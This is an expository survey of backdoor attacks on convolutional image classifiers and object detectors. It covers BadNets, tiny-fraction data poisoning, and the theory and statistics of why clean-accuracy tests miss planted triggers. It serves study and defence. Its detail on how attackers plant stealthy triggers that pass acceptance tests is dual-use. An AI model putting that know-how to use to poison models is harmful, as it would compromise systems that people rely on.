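# Backdoors in convolutional networks: why clean tests miss them and how the network represents the trigger

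## What a backdoored network is and how it is tested

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has planted, either during training or by editing the network's weights, and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image network, the trigger can be a small coloured square in a corner of the picture or a real object such as a pair of glasses. A backdoored network performs about as well as an honestly trained one on images without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it gives an answer chosen by the attacker, usually one fixed class called the target class. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

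Research on backdoors began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first attack of this kind. A few months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported similar attacks on face recognition. The literature has since grown large. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Most tested their methods on images, typically with convolutional networks.

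### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. A convolutional neural network processes this grid in layers. Each convolutional layer uses filters, which are small blocks of weights a few pixels across. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and moves the filter along by a fixed step. It applies a non-linear function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting grid is a feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters run over the earlier feature maps and respond to larger shapes. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by replacing each small block of values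 with its average or maximum.

The small network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits takes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Sixteen filters of 5 × 5 produce 16 feature maps of 24 × 24, which pooling reduces to 12 × 12. Another 32 filters, each spanning all 16 maps, produce 32 maps of 8 × 8, which pooling reduces to 4 × 4. That leaves 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns them into 512 new numbers, and a last layer turns those into ten scores, one per digit.

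The list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for an image is the image's feature vector. In the digit network the natural choice is the list of 512 just before the scores. If $h$ is this vector, the last layer gives class $k$ the score

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, accordingly treat a network as two parts: a feature extractor, which produces the vector, and a classifier, which turns it into class scores.

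Suppose a trigger changes an image's feature vector from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The score of class $k$ then changes by $w_k \cdot \delta$, and the target class $t$ wins if, for every other class $k$, $(w_t - w_k) \cdot \delta$ exceeds $z_k - z_t$, the lead that $k$ had over $t$ before the trigger was added. With ten classes, this condition depends on at most nine directions in feature space. In the remaining 503 or more dimensions of the digit network, $\delta$ can take any value without changing the predicted class. An investigator can therefore learn little from the wrong prediction about how the network represents the trigger.

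### Boxes, overlap and background

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole image, while an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, does this with three connected networks. A convolutional network computes feature maps for the whole image, a second network proposes regions that may contain an object, and a third classifies the contents of each region. Each region therefore has its own feature vector. The output is a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class.

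Evaluators compare a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. For example, two boxes of 10 × 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. Evaluators commonly accept a detection when the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

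A backdoor attack on an object detector can make it assign triggered objects to a target class (a misclassification attack) or miss them (a disappearance attack). Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that a disappearance attack can count as a misclassification attack whose target class is the background. Detectors need some way to discard most regions of a photograph, which contain nothing of interest. The paper explains that some designs have an explicit background class with its own score, while others treat a box as background when all its class scores are low.

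The standard overall score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes in the test set by the network's confidence and goes down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes, often also over several IoU thresholds. On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, the three object detectors that Dunnett and colleagues trained without a backdoor scored between 37.0 and 50.4 out of 100. Because mAP is one number for the whole test set, it doesn't show how the network handled any particular object.

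### Clean tests and attack success

A clean test evaluates a network on images that carry no trigger. The result is reported as accuracy for a classifier and usually as mean average precision (mAP) for an object detector. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in an earlier *SoK* on how trigger size, position and colour affect attacks, measure how much a backdoor harms performance by the clean accuracy drop, which is the difference in accuracy between the backdoored network and one without a backdoor on the same held-out clean images.

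The attack success rate is the share of triggered images, or triggered objects, on which the planted behaviour occurs. Careful evaluations leave out images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success. Object detectors need another measure alongside this rate, because the network can draw a second box with the correct class around the same object.

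Not every study reports both figures. In the review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences gave an attack success rate, but only about 48% gave clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%. Over 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of the evidence about backdoors therefore comes from images far simpler than those a deployed system handles.

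### What the attacker controls

The weaker attacker can alter only data. The attacker slips examples into the training set, often with false labels, and the victim then trains the network as usual. The poisoning fraction, π, is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The defence papers most often use 1% or 5%, but it can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data, and about 50 altered images in a set of some 600,000 (π of roughly 0.008%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Their triggers included a real pair of reading glasses, which worked on different people photographed from different angles. Some attackers cannot change the labels, and NIST notes that such attacks typically need more altered examples.

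A stronger attacker controls the training itself. This could be a company paid to train a network, or the author of a network that others download. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user chooses an architecture, sends it to the trainer, and receives a set of weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the network on labelled images they have kept back and reject it if its accuracy falls below a level fixed in advance. The attacker never sees these images but knows about the test, so they must train the network to pass it. They must also fit the backdoor into the weights, because the user would notice if they added a separate trigger-recognising module to the architecture.

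Attackers must get the trigger into an image after training, no matter what they control during training. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

Conclusions about a network's internals depend on whether the attacker controls training or only alters the data. If the attacker only alters data, ordinary training determines how the network represents the trigger. An attacker who runs the training can also shape that representation, so a regularity that holds for networks trained on poisoned data may fail for a maliciously trained one. In object detectors, Dunnett and colleagues found that altered data alone implanted backdoors unreliably, and their own attack assumes control of training.

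### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with the MNIST handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one series of experiments, they trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits so that, for example, it would label a 1 with the trigger as a 5. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and sometimes lower. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

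In a second design, the trigger moved every digit up by one, so a triggered 3 became a 4. The clean error was 0.50% for the honest network and 0.48% for the backdoored one, which missed the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images. At least in this network, the trigger's change to the feature vector had to depend on the digit. If the trigger added the same $\delta$ to every feature vector, it would add the same constant $c_k$ to the score of class $k$ on every image. Turning 0 into 1 would then require $c_1 > c_0$, turning 1 into 2 would require $c_2 > c_1$, and so on up to turning 9 into 0, which would require $c_0 > c_9$. These inequalities cannot all hold.

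For a more realistic case, Gu and colleagues turned to traffic signs and trained an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. Later work tends to overlook their use of a detector. Dunnett and colleagues cite *BadNets* as work on classification and date backdoors in object detection from a 2022 paper, BadDet. This is partly understandable, because Gu and colleagues scored their detector almost as if it were a classifier, by accuracy per class. They did not report mAP or the number of missed signs or surplus boxes.

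The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The planted behaviour was to label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, clean | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
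| Speed-limit signs, clean | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs, clean | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Average accuracy would give a user little reason to reject any of the three backdoored networks. But all three lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on that class fell by 12 points, while the average fell by only 2.9. Gu and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so some of these losses may be due to chance. A user would also have had no clean version of the network for comparison, which is one of several reasons why clean accuracy is such weak evidence that a network has no backdoor.

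In a further experiment, the yellow square was meant to produce any wrong class. This experiment also tested the honest network on signs with the square, a control missing from the table. That network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square by itself did some damage. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean signs to 1.3% on signs with the square, far more than the square alone could explain. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

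They then examined the networks' internals and found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and stickers there vary in size and angle. But they report that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of those networks were active if and only if the trigger was present. Their evidence is that average activations differed clearly between clean and triggered images. This comparison does not establish whether other image content that resembles the sticker would activate the same neurons.

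These neurons kept responding when the network moved to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs and left its convolutional layers unchanged. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% scored by a network derived from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor was weaker after retraining on clean data, but it was still there.

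### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a network's response to a trigger generally differs in kind from its response to ordinary image content. Neurons that respond to a sticker and apparently to nothing else suggest that it does. On one view, the trigger changes the feature vector along its own directions, a trigger subspace, which a search could in principle find. Dunnett and colleagues describe their own attack as acting within a "trigger-specific feature subspace". On another view, which NIST attributes to Khaddaj and colleagues, a trigger is a feature like any other and can't be distinguished from the natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack, such as that the trigger is the strongest feature present. A third view, from cryptography, is that under certain assumptions an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor so that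 no efficient test can distinguish the network from one trained honestly.

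## Why accuracy on clean images says so little

All three views accept that a backdoored network can score as well on clean images as one without a backdoor. Part of the reason is that a clean test estimates accuracy on images from the usual source, which seldom or never contain the trigger. If two networks give the same output on every clean image and differ only when the trigger is present, they will get the same score on any clean test, no matter how large it is.

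The MNIST trigger used by Gu and colleagues is a simple example because they placed it in a corner that is always dark in clean images. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so a dark corner pixel contributes zero whatever its weight. That weight could be large enough to determine the output whenever the pixel lights up, without changing clean accuracy.

A trigger that is a real object can appear in a clean test by accident. If one face in 10,000 wore the glasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger, a test of 10,000 faces would have a 63% chance of including at least one such face. But this would add perhaps one error to the about 700 that a network with 93% accuracy already makes.

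This argument shows only that a perfectly hidden backdoor is possible. In experiments, backdoors usually lower accuracy on clean images only slightly, even though the network must learn the planted behaviour from falsely labelled examples, with the same weights it uses for everything else. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with plain label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and leaves the images alone. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy, while backdoors changed clean accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points across all the classifiers and poisoning fractions in the study. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, the largest loss was 3.3 points, in a linear classifier with 20% of the data poisoned, and the attack success rate was still above 99%. Object detectors can lose more, up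 to six points of mAP with the attack of Dunnett and colleagues.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a learning problem allows a backdoor. They consider two classes and a true rule $h^*$ that labels every example correctly. The learner has a fixed collection of functions $\mathcal{H}$ and picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. They define a trigger as a change that doesn't alter the true label of a clean example. For instance, a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign.

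Manoj and Blum's central quantity is the memorization capacity, an idea they describe as "learning two classifiers in one". Given $k$ separate sets of inputs, there are $2^k$ ways to give each set a label. If, for every such labeling, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a function that gives those labels and agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability one, then $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ irrelevant sets on top of the true rule. The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$.

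They prove that an attacker who alters data can plant a backdoor if this capacity, counting only sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and that no such attack can succeed if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of altered examples sufficient for an attack depends on the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$ and the success rate the attacker wants, but it does not grow with the amount of clean data. The poisoning fraction can therefore shrink towards zero as the training set grows, which fits the tiny fraction that was enough for Chen and colleagues.

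In a linear classifier, the capacity can come from dimensions that clean data don't use. If inputs have $d$ dimensions and clean data occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d - s$. A pixel that is dark in every clean image is one such unused dimension. But if the boundary must pass through the origin and clean data fill a convex region, any change to the boundary would mislabel some clean data, so the capacity is zero and there is no room for a backdoor.

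Even when clean data covers the whole input space, a backdoor can still be possible. Manoj and Blum consider data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with a true rule that changes sign $s$ times and a learner whose functions can change sign up to $d$ times. The capacity is then at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Two spare sign changes are enough to give a single point the wrong label, and that point has zero probability of appearing in a clean test.

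The memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. This limit is very high for large networks, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, so it is reasonable to expect that convolutional networks have capacity to spare. Manoj and Blum did not calculate the memorization capacity of a convolutional network, however, and their theory does not address how a network represents the trigger. The theory assumes that some function in $\mathcal{H}$ fits both the clean and the altered data without error. It also requires exact agreement with the true rule on clean data, so it cannot predict how much clean accuracy changes when the agreement is only approximate.

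Someone who has the training data can do better than a clean test. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training can reveal altered examples. This method trains a network to give the right answer even after the worst change from a permitted set. If the trigger belongs to that set, the network can't do this and also fit the false labels, so its training error stays high. In their MNIST experiments, this error rose with the share of altered examples. But the method requires the training set and a good idea of which triggers are possible. In Gu and colleagues' setting, the user receives only the finished weights and has neither.

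### Why the clean classes hardly move

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how much clean accuracy falls. They replace images with vectors from Gaussian distributions, which form bell-shaped clouds around their centres. The training data consist of three such clusters:

| Cluster | Share of training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $\mu$ | +1 |
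| Clean target class | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | −1 |
| Poisoned examples | $\pi/2$ | $\mu + \alpha v$ | −1 |

The vector $v$ is the direction of the trigger and $\alpha$ is its strength. All three clusters have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In this model, $\pi$ is the altered share of the source class alone, so $\pi = 0.01$ means that the attacker has altered 0.5% of the whole training set.

The network is a single neuron with the output

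$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c.$$

A positive output means the source class, and a negative output means the target class. Without the middle term, this is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term squares the component of $x$ along a direction $u$, so it responds to large values of either sign, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Training adjusts $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimize the average squared difference between output and label. Seddik and Seddik compute this average over the whole distribution, as if the training data were unlimited.

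Training on clean data alone sets $\beta$ to zero. The two clean clusters are mirror images, so $(u \cdot x)^2$ has the same distribution in both and gives no information about the class. The accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $S$, where $S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}$ is the distance from each class centre to the boundary in units of the spread. For $S = 1.5$, the accuracy is 93.3%.

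Poisoned examples lie far out along the trigger direction, where clean data are rare, and they all carry the target label. Large values of $(u \cdot x)^2$ now go together with that label, so training makes $\beta$ negative. When $u$ points along the trigger (after correction for the spread) and the trigger is unrelated to the class difference,

$$\beta = -\frac{\pi A^2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{S^2}{1+S^2}\right) + O(\pi^2), \qquad A = \alpha T, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

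$A$ is the distance by which the trigger moves an example, in units of the spread, and $O(\pi^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\pi^2$ when $\pi$ becomes small. The poison has switched on an idle unit, which has little effect on clean examples because $(u \cdot x)^2$ averages 1 on them, compared with $A^2 + 1$ on triggered ones.

For $S = 1.5$, $A = 5$ and $\pi = 0.01$, the exact formulae of Seddik and Seddik give these average outputs:

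| | Honest neuron | Backdoored neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Clean target class | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Source class with trigger | 0.69 | −0.28 |

The squared term lowers the average output by 0.92 for triggered examples and by less than 0.04 for clean ones, and the constant $c$ offsets most of the drop on clean examples. The attack success rate is about 68%, compared with 7% for the neuron without the backdoor, which is its ordinary error rate on the source class. A linear classifier trained on the same data would reach only about 14%.

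Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy is $\Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$ for any direction $u$, any trigger strength and any angle between the trigger and the class difference. This is because the honest neuron is already the best possible classifier for the two clean clusters, and near a maximum, accuracy falls with the square of a small shift in the boundary. The poison shifts the boundary in proportion to $\pi$, so accuracy falls in proportion to $\pi^2$. The argument fails for a network that has not reached the maximum, because its accuracy could change in proportion to $\pi$, in either direction.

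They also tested the theory with clusters whose centres and spread they estimated from real images. For the MNIST digits 3 and 8, at $\pi = 0.01$ and the weakest trigger they tabulate, the attack success rate was 0.97 with feature learning, where $u$ was adapted to the poisoned data. It was 0.15 without feature learning, where the neuron was just a linear classifier. With feature learning, clean accuracy was 0.97 at every poisoning fraction and trigger strength.

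The linear classifier, however, had a clean accuracy of only 0.85. According to the theory, the two should have been equally accurate, so some factor outside the theory must account for the gap, and it may also explain part of the difference in attack success. The results on purely synthetic data are a fairer comparison, because both versions had a clean accuracy of 0.93. At $\pi = 0.01$ with the strongest trigger, their attack success rates were 0.70 and 0.33. These results are rather coarse evidence that poison does not affect clean accuracy. Seddik and Seddik give accuracies to two decimal places and tabulate none for unpoisoned data, so a loss of a few tenths of a point would not show.

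In the model, the trigger strength needed also depends on how many examples the attacker alters. With a hundredth as many altered examples, a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, but the neuron with feature learning needs one only about three times as strong. Seddik and Seddik likewise found in experiments that an actual network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were frozen.

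The main simplification is that $u$ points along the trigger from the start. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ together with everything else, its overlap with the trigger direction was 95% of the maximum for $A = 4$ but only 64% for $A = 16$. The neuron also has just one non-linear unit, which is idle on clean data. We can't infer from this unit learning to respond to the trigger whether a deep network, with thousands of units already in use, would dedicate any of them to it.

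### Looking at each class separately

The first-order changes vanish only in the average over both classes. For small $\pi$, and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, accuracy on the source class falls by

$$\pi\,\varphi(S)\,\frac{1+S^2}{S},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and accuracy on the target class rises by the same amount. With $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.01$, each class moves by 0.28 percentage points. The strength of the trigger does not appear in the formula. The cause is the relabelling, which moves the average label from zero to $-\pi$ and so tilts the neuron towards the target class. Ordinary labelling mistakes in one direction would do the same, so even a clear shift would not prove that there is a trigger. With the strong trigger of the worked example the changes no longer cancel: the source class loses nearly 0.3 points and the target class gains only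 0.03.

In this model, a tester could use the shift to detect the backdoor. A neuron without a backdoor is equally accurate on both classes by symmetry, so a gap of 0.56 points between them would be suspicious, and about 32,000 test images would be enough to distinguish it from chance. Real classes have no such symmetry. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, with equally many examples of each class, ranges from 91.4% for automobiles to 62.5% for cats. Without a clean copy of the network for comparison, a tester couldn't tell whether a backdoor had lowered the accuracy on cats by half a point.

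The direction of the shift isn't a reliable guide either. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the target class lost accuracy, whereas the Gaussian model predicts a gain. Those networks were object detectors trained on a small dataset, so the result doesn't refute the model. But a tester would not know whether to look for a gain or a loss.

Even a clean copy of the network would give only an imprecise baseline for accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports many training runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The average accuracy was 94.42%, some runs exceeded 95%, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a full point. The paper attributes nearly all of this variation to the limited size of the test set and very little to real differences in quality.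 A shift of 0.28 points is well within the variation between networks without backdoors.

### How many test images it would take

Overall accuracy requires far larger tests. If a network is right with probability $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.93$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, this is 0.0026, or about 0.26 percentage points. If $\pi = 0.01$ and the fall in accuracy is exactly $\pi^2$, it is 0.0001, or 0.01 points. That is one twenty-sixth of the standard error. For the fall to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the test would need

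$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.93 \times 0.07}{0.0001^2} \approx 25 \text{ million images.}$$

This calculation sets the constant in front of $\pi^2$ to one, but a strong trigger can make it much larger. In the worked example with $A = 5$, clean accuracy falls from 93.32% to 93.19%, a drop of about $13\pi^2$. About 150,000 images would then be enough. Some organisations could obtain that many, though it is 15 times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

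Both figures assume that the tester knows the honest network's accuracy exactly. If the tester must measure it on another set of images of the same size, the requirement doubles. Testing both networks on the same images can reduce the requirement, because only the images they disagree on then matter, but this again requires a clean copy. Even a tester who established a fall of 0.13 points would learn only that the network is slightly worse than another one, which can happen for many innocent reasons.

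### Stronger triggers and limited data

Real training sets are finite, which changes how poison affects clean accuracy. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study linear classifiers on two Gaussian clusters when the number of values per image, $p$, is comparable to the number of training examples, $n$. They vary the trigger's strength in the training data and keep the trigger in the test images fixed. In their model, clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger.

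If the trigger has zero strength, the altered examples are just mislabelled images, and the classifier can fit them only by distorting what it learns about the two classes. This kind of label flipping visibly lowered accuracy in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. As the trigger becomes stronger, the classifier can fit the altered examples by the trigger alone, and their false labels interfere less with what it learns about the classes. With a very strong trigger, it approaches, but never improves on, the classifier that training without the altered examples would have produced.

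Whether this shows up in accuracy depends on the amount of data. Let $h = w \cdot \mu$ measure how well the classifier's weights line up with the true difference between the classes. Leaving aside a small term for the trigger, clean accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{a h^2 + \zeta}}\right),$$

where $a$ is a constant that depends on the data and $\zeta$ is noise in the learned weights, which grows in proportion to $p/n$. With unlimited data $\zeta$ is zero, $h$ cancels, and accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{a})$ whatever the strength of the trigger. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik, who assume unlimited data and find no first-order change. With limited data $\zeta$ is positive, and a larger $h$ gives higher accuracy.

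Flynn and colleagues estimated the size of each term for a linear classifier that separates airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values and there were about 9,600 training images, so $p/n$ was 0.32. The class difference accounted for 79.9% of the variance of the classifier's output on clean images, the noise for 19.7%, and the trigger for less than 0.5%. The weights that respond to the trigger thus have almost no influence on the output for clean images, so accuracy on those images does not reveal the backdoor.

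The attack success rate, by contrast, rises with the strength $\alpha$ of the training trigger, peaks and then declines. For the squared loss, the classifier's weight along the trigger direction is proportional to $\alpha/(B + C\alpha^2)$, where $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the altered examples, but it may be too small for the weaker trigger in the test images. Up to the peak, clean accuracy and attack success rise together, so of two networks in this range, the one with the more effective backdoor also has the better clean accuracy.

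Flynn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, on airplanes and automobiles. They used a poisoning fraction of 5% and a small trigger in the corner, and averaged 25 runs for each trigger strength. Clean accuracy again rose with trigger strength, and attack success again peaked. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, so the only evidence for ResNet-18 is that its curves have the same shape, and they tested this on just one pair of classes.

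Flynn and colleagues also find that a trigger of a given strength has the most effect along directions in which the images vary least. The formula for $T$ above implies the same, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is large where the variance is small. In their text, however, Seddik and Seddik mistakenly say that a large $T$ means the trigger lies along directions in which the data already vary.

### Learning the trigger alongside the classes

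None of these models contains a convolutional layer. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a small network that has one and follow its filters through training. They treat an image as a set of patches, one of which holds a class feature while the others hold noise. The class feature is one of $K$ vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$, with a sign that gives the class. The attacker replaces one of the noise patches with a trigger vector $v$ and gives the triggered examples the target label. The network applies each filter to every patch, passes the results through a non-linear function and sums the outputs.

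At each training step, a filter moves by a weighted sum of the patches it has seen. Li and Liu split this movement into parts along the class features, along the trigger and along the noise. They assume that $v$ is at right angles to every class feature. If a filter $w$ moves by some amount $b$ along the trigger, its response to class feature $u_k$ becomes

$$(w + b v) \cdot u_k = w \cdot u_k + b\,(v \cdot u_k) = w \cdot u_k,$$

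so it has not changed. The network can learn the trigger without disturbing what it knows about the classes. The altered examples do some harm in another way, because they still contain a class feature and now pair it with the wrong label. That pulls the filters backwards along $u_k$. But when altered examples are a vanishing share of the training set, the correctly labelled ones outweigh them.

Li and Liu prove that, with high probability, the trained network then has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Learning the class features takes a number of training steps of the same order as it would without poison. In the same model, a network trained only on clean data has a low attack success rate, so the trigger has little effect without poisoned training data.

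In a triggered image, the class feature points to the true class and the trigger points to the target class. In this model, the trigger determines the prediction because of how the network is trained. If the response to the class feature outgrew the response to the trigger, the network would begin to misclassify the altered training examples. Those examples would then dominate the updates and restore the trigger's advantage. The clean examples would do little to counter this, because the network already fits them well and they produce only small updates.

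Experiments support parts of this account. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Li and Liu found that the network's error on triggered images fell faster than its error on clean ones during the first five passes through the data. They also trained networks on MNIST with different amounts of data and poison. With 4,000 training images, they obtained these results, in per cent:

| Poisoning fraction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
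|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.41 | 99.47 | 99.41 | 99.41 | 99.57 | 99.52 |
| Attack success rate | 0.78 | 1.01 | 85.76 | 96.30 | 99.22 | 99.66 |

Three of these networks have exactly the same clean accuracy, 99.41%, but the backdoor failed to take hold in one, works on most triggered images in another, and works on nearly all of them in the third. The network with the highest clean accuracy has an attack success rate above 99%. Almost any network scores above 99% on MNIST, so clean accuracy had little room to vary, but the table still shows that a network can score well on clean images regardless of how well its backdoor works.

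The theory describes a much simpler model than a deep network, with two classes, one trainable layer, a trigger that is always the same vector, and class features that never overlap. Its most important assumption is that the trigger is at right angles to the class features. Flynn and colleagues similarly require the trigger in their model to be nearly unrelated to the class difference. Seddik and Seddik make the same assumption when they calculate how strong a trigger must be, though their result on clean accuracy holds for any angle.

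For triggers such as a small patch in a corner, the assumption is plausible in pixel space, since corners contain little information about what a picture shows. But a deep network classifies by its later feature vectors, and training could make these similar for the trigger and the target class even if their pixels have nothing in common. These models therefore explain how a trigger direction separate from the class features would protect clean accuracy, but they aren't evidence that trained networks have one. Li and Liu suggest that trigger and class features need only have limited overlap, rather than be at right angles, but they do not prove this.

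## The view that the trigger has a subspace of its own

In the models of Li and Liu and of Seddik and Seddik, the backdoor preserves clean accuracy because the trigger has a direction that the classes do not use. On the subspace view, trained networks also have such a direction. The trigger adds a component to the feature vector. Clean images lack this component, so the output layer can give it large weights without changing clean predictions. This would also explain why Gu and colleagues found neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

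In symbols, the feature vector is

$$h = h_{\text{clean}} + m\,t,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and $t$ is the trigger's contribution. This equation holds for every network, because one can always define $t$ as the difference between an image's feature vectors with and without the trigger. It only becomes a claim once conditions on $t$ are added. One possible condition is constancy, which means that $t$ is roughly the same for every image, so that a single trigger direction describes it. Another is separation, which means that $t$ points where clean feature vectors have little or no component. A trigger with a subspace of its own needs separation, but much of the evidence concerns constancy.

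### Two small networks

Suppose a network has three features and distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. A clean stop sign has the feature vector (3, 1, 0) and a clean speed-limit sign has (1, 3, 0). Without a backdoor, the output layer has weights (1, 0, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1, 0) for "speed limit", so each sign gets a score of 3 for its own class and 1 for the other.

In network A, a sticker adds $t = (0, 0, 2)$, and the weights for "speed limit" are (0, 1, 2) instead of (0, 1, 0):

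| | Feature vector | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Stop sign with sticker | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 |

The extra weight has no effect on clean signs because it multiplies a zero. The separation does not have to be perfect. If something yellow in the background gives a clean stop sign the vector (3, 1, 0.5), its "speed limit" score rises to 2, still too low to change the prediction. The two scores are equal only when the third feature reaches 1, half of what the sticker adds. Good clean accuracy therefore shows at most that clean images rarely reach that point along the trigger direction.

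Network B has the same clean feature vectors and the honest output weights, but its earlier layers add (0, 4, 0) to the feature vector when the sticker is present. A stop sign with the sticker then has the vector (3, 5, 0) and again scores 3 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit". In network B the trigger uses the speed-limit feature and has no dimension of its own, yet the two networks give the same scores in all three cases. Evidence for the subspace view therefore has to come from the features, not the scores.

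### Proposition G.6

*BadDet+*, a paper on object detectors, gives the most explicit formal statement of the view. Its abstract states that theoretical analysis "confirms" that the attack acts within a trigger-specific subspace. The analysis is in an appendix, where Dunnett and colleagues call it "lightweight" and meant to build intuition. They did not measure the features of any network.

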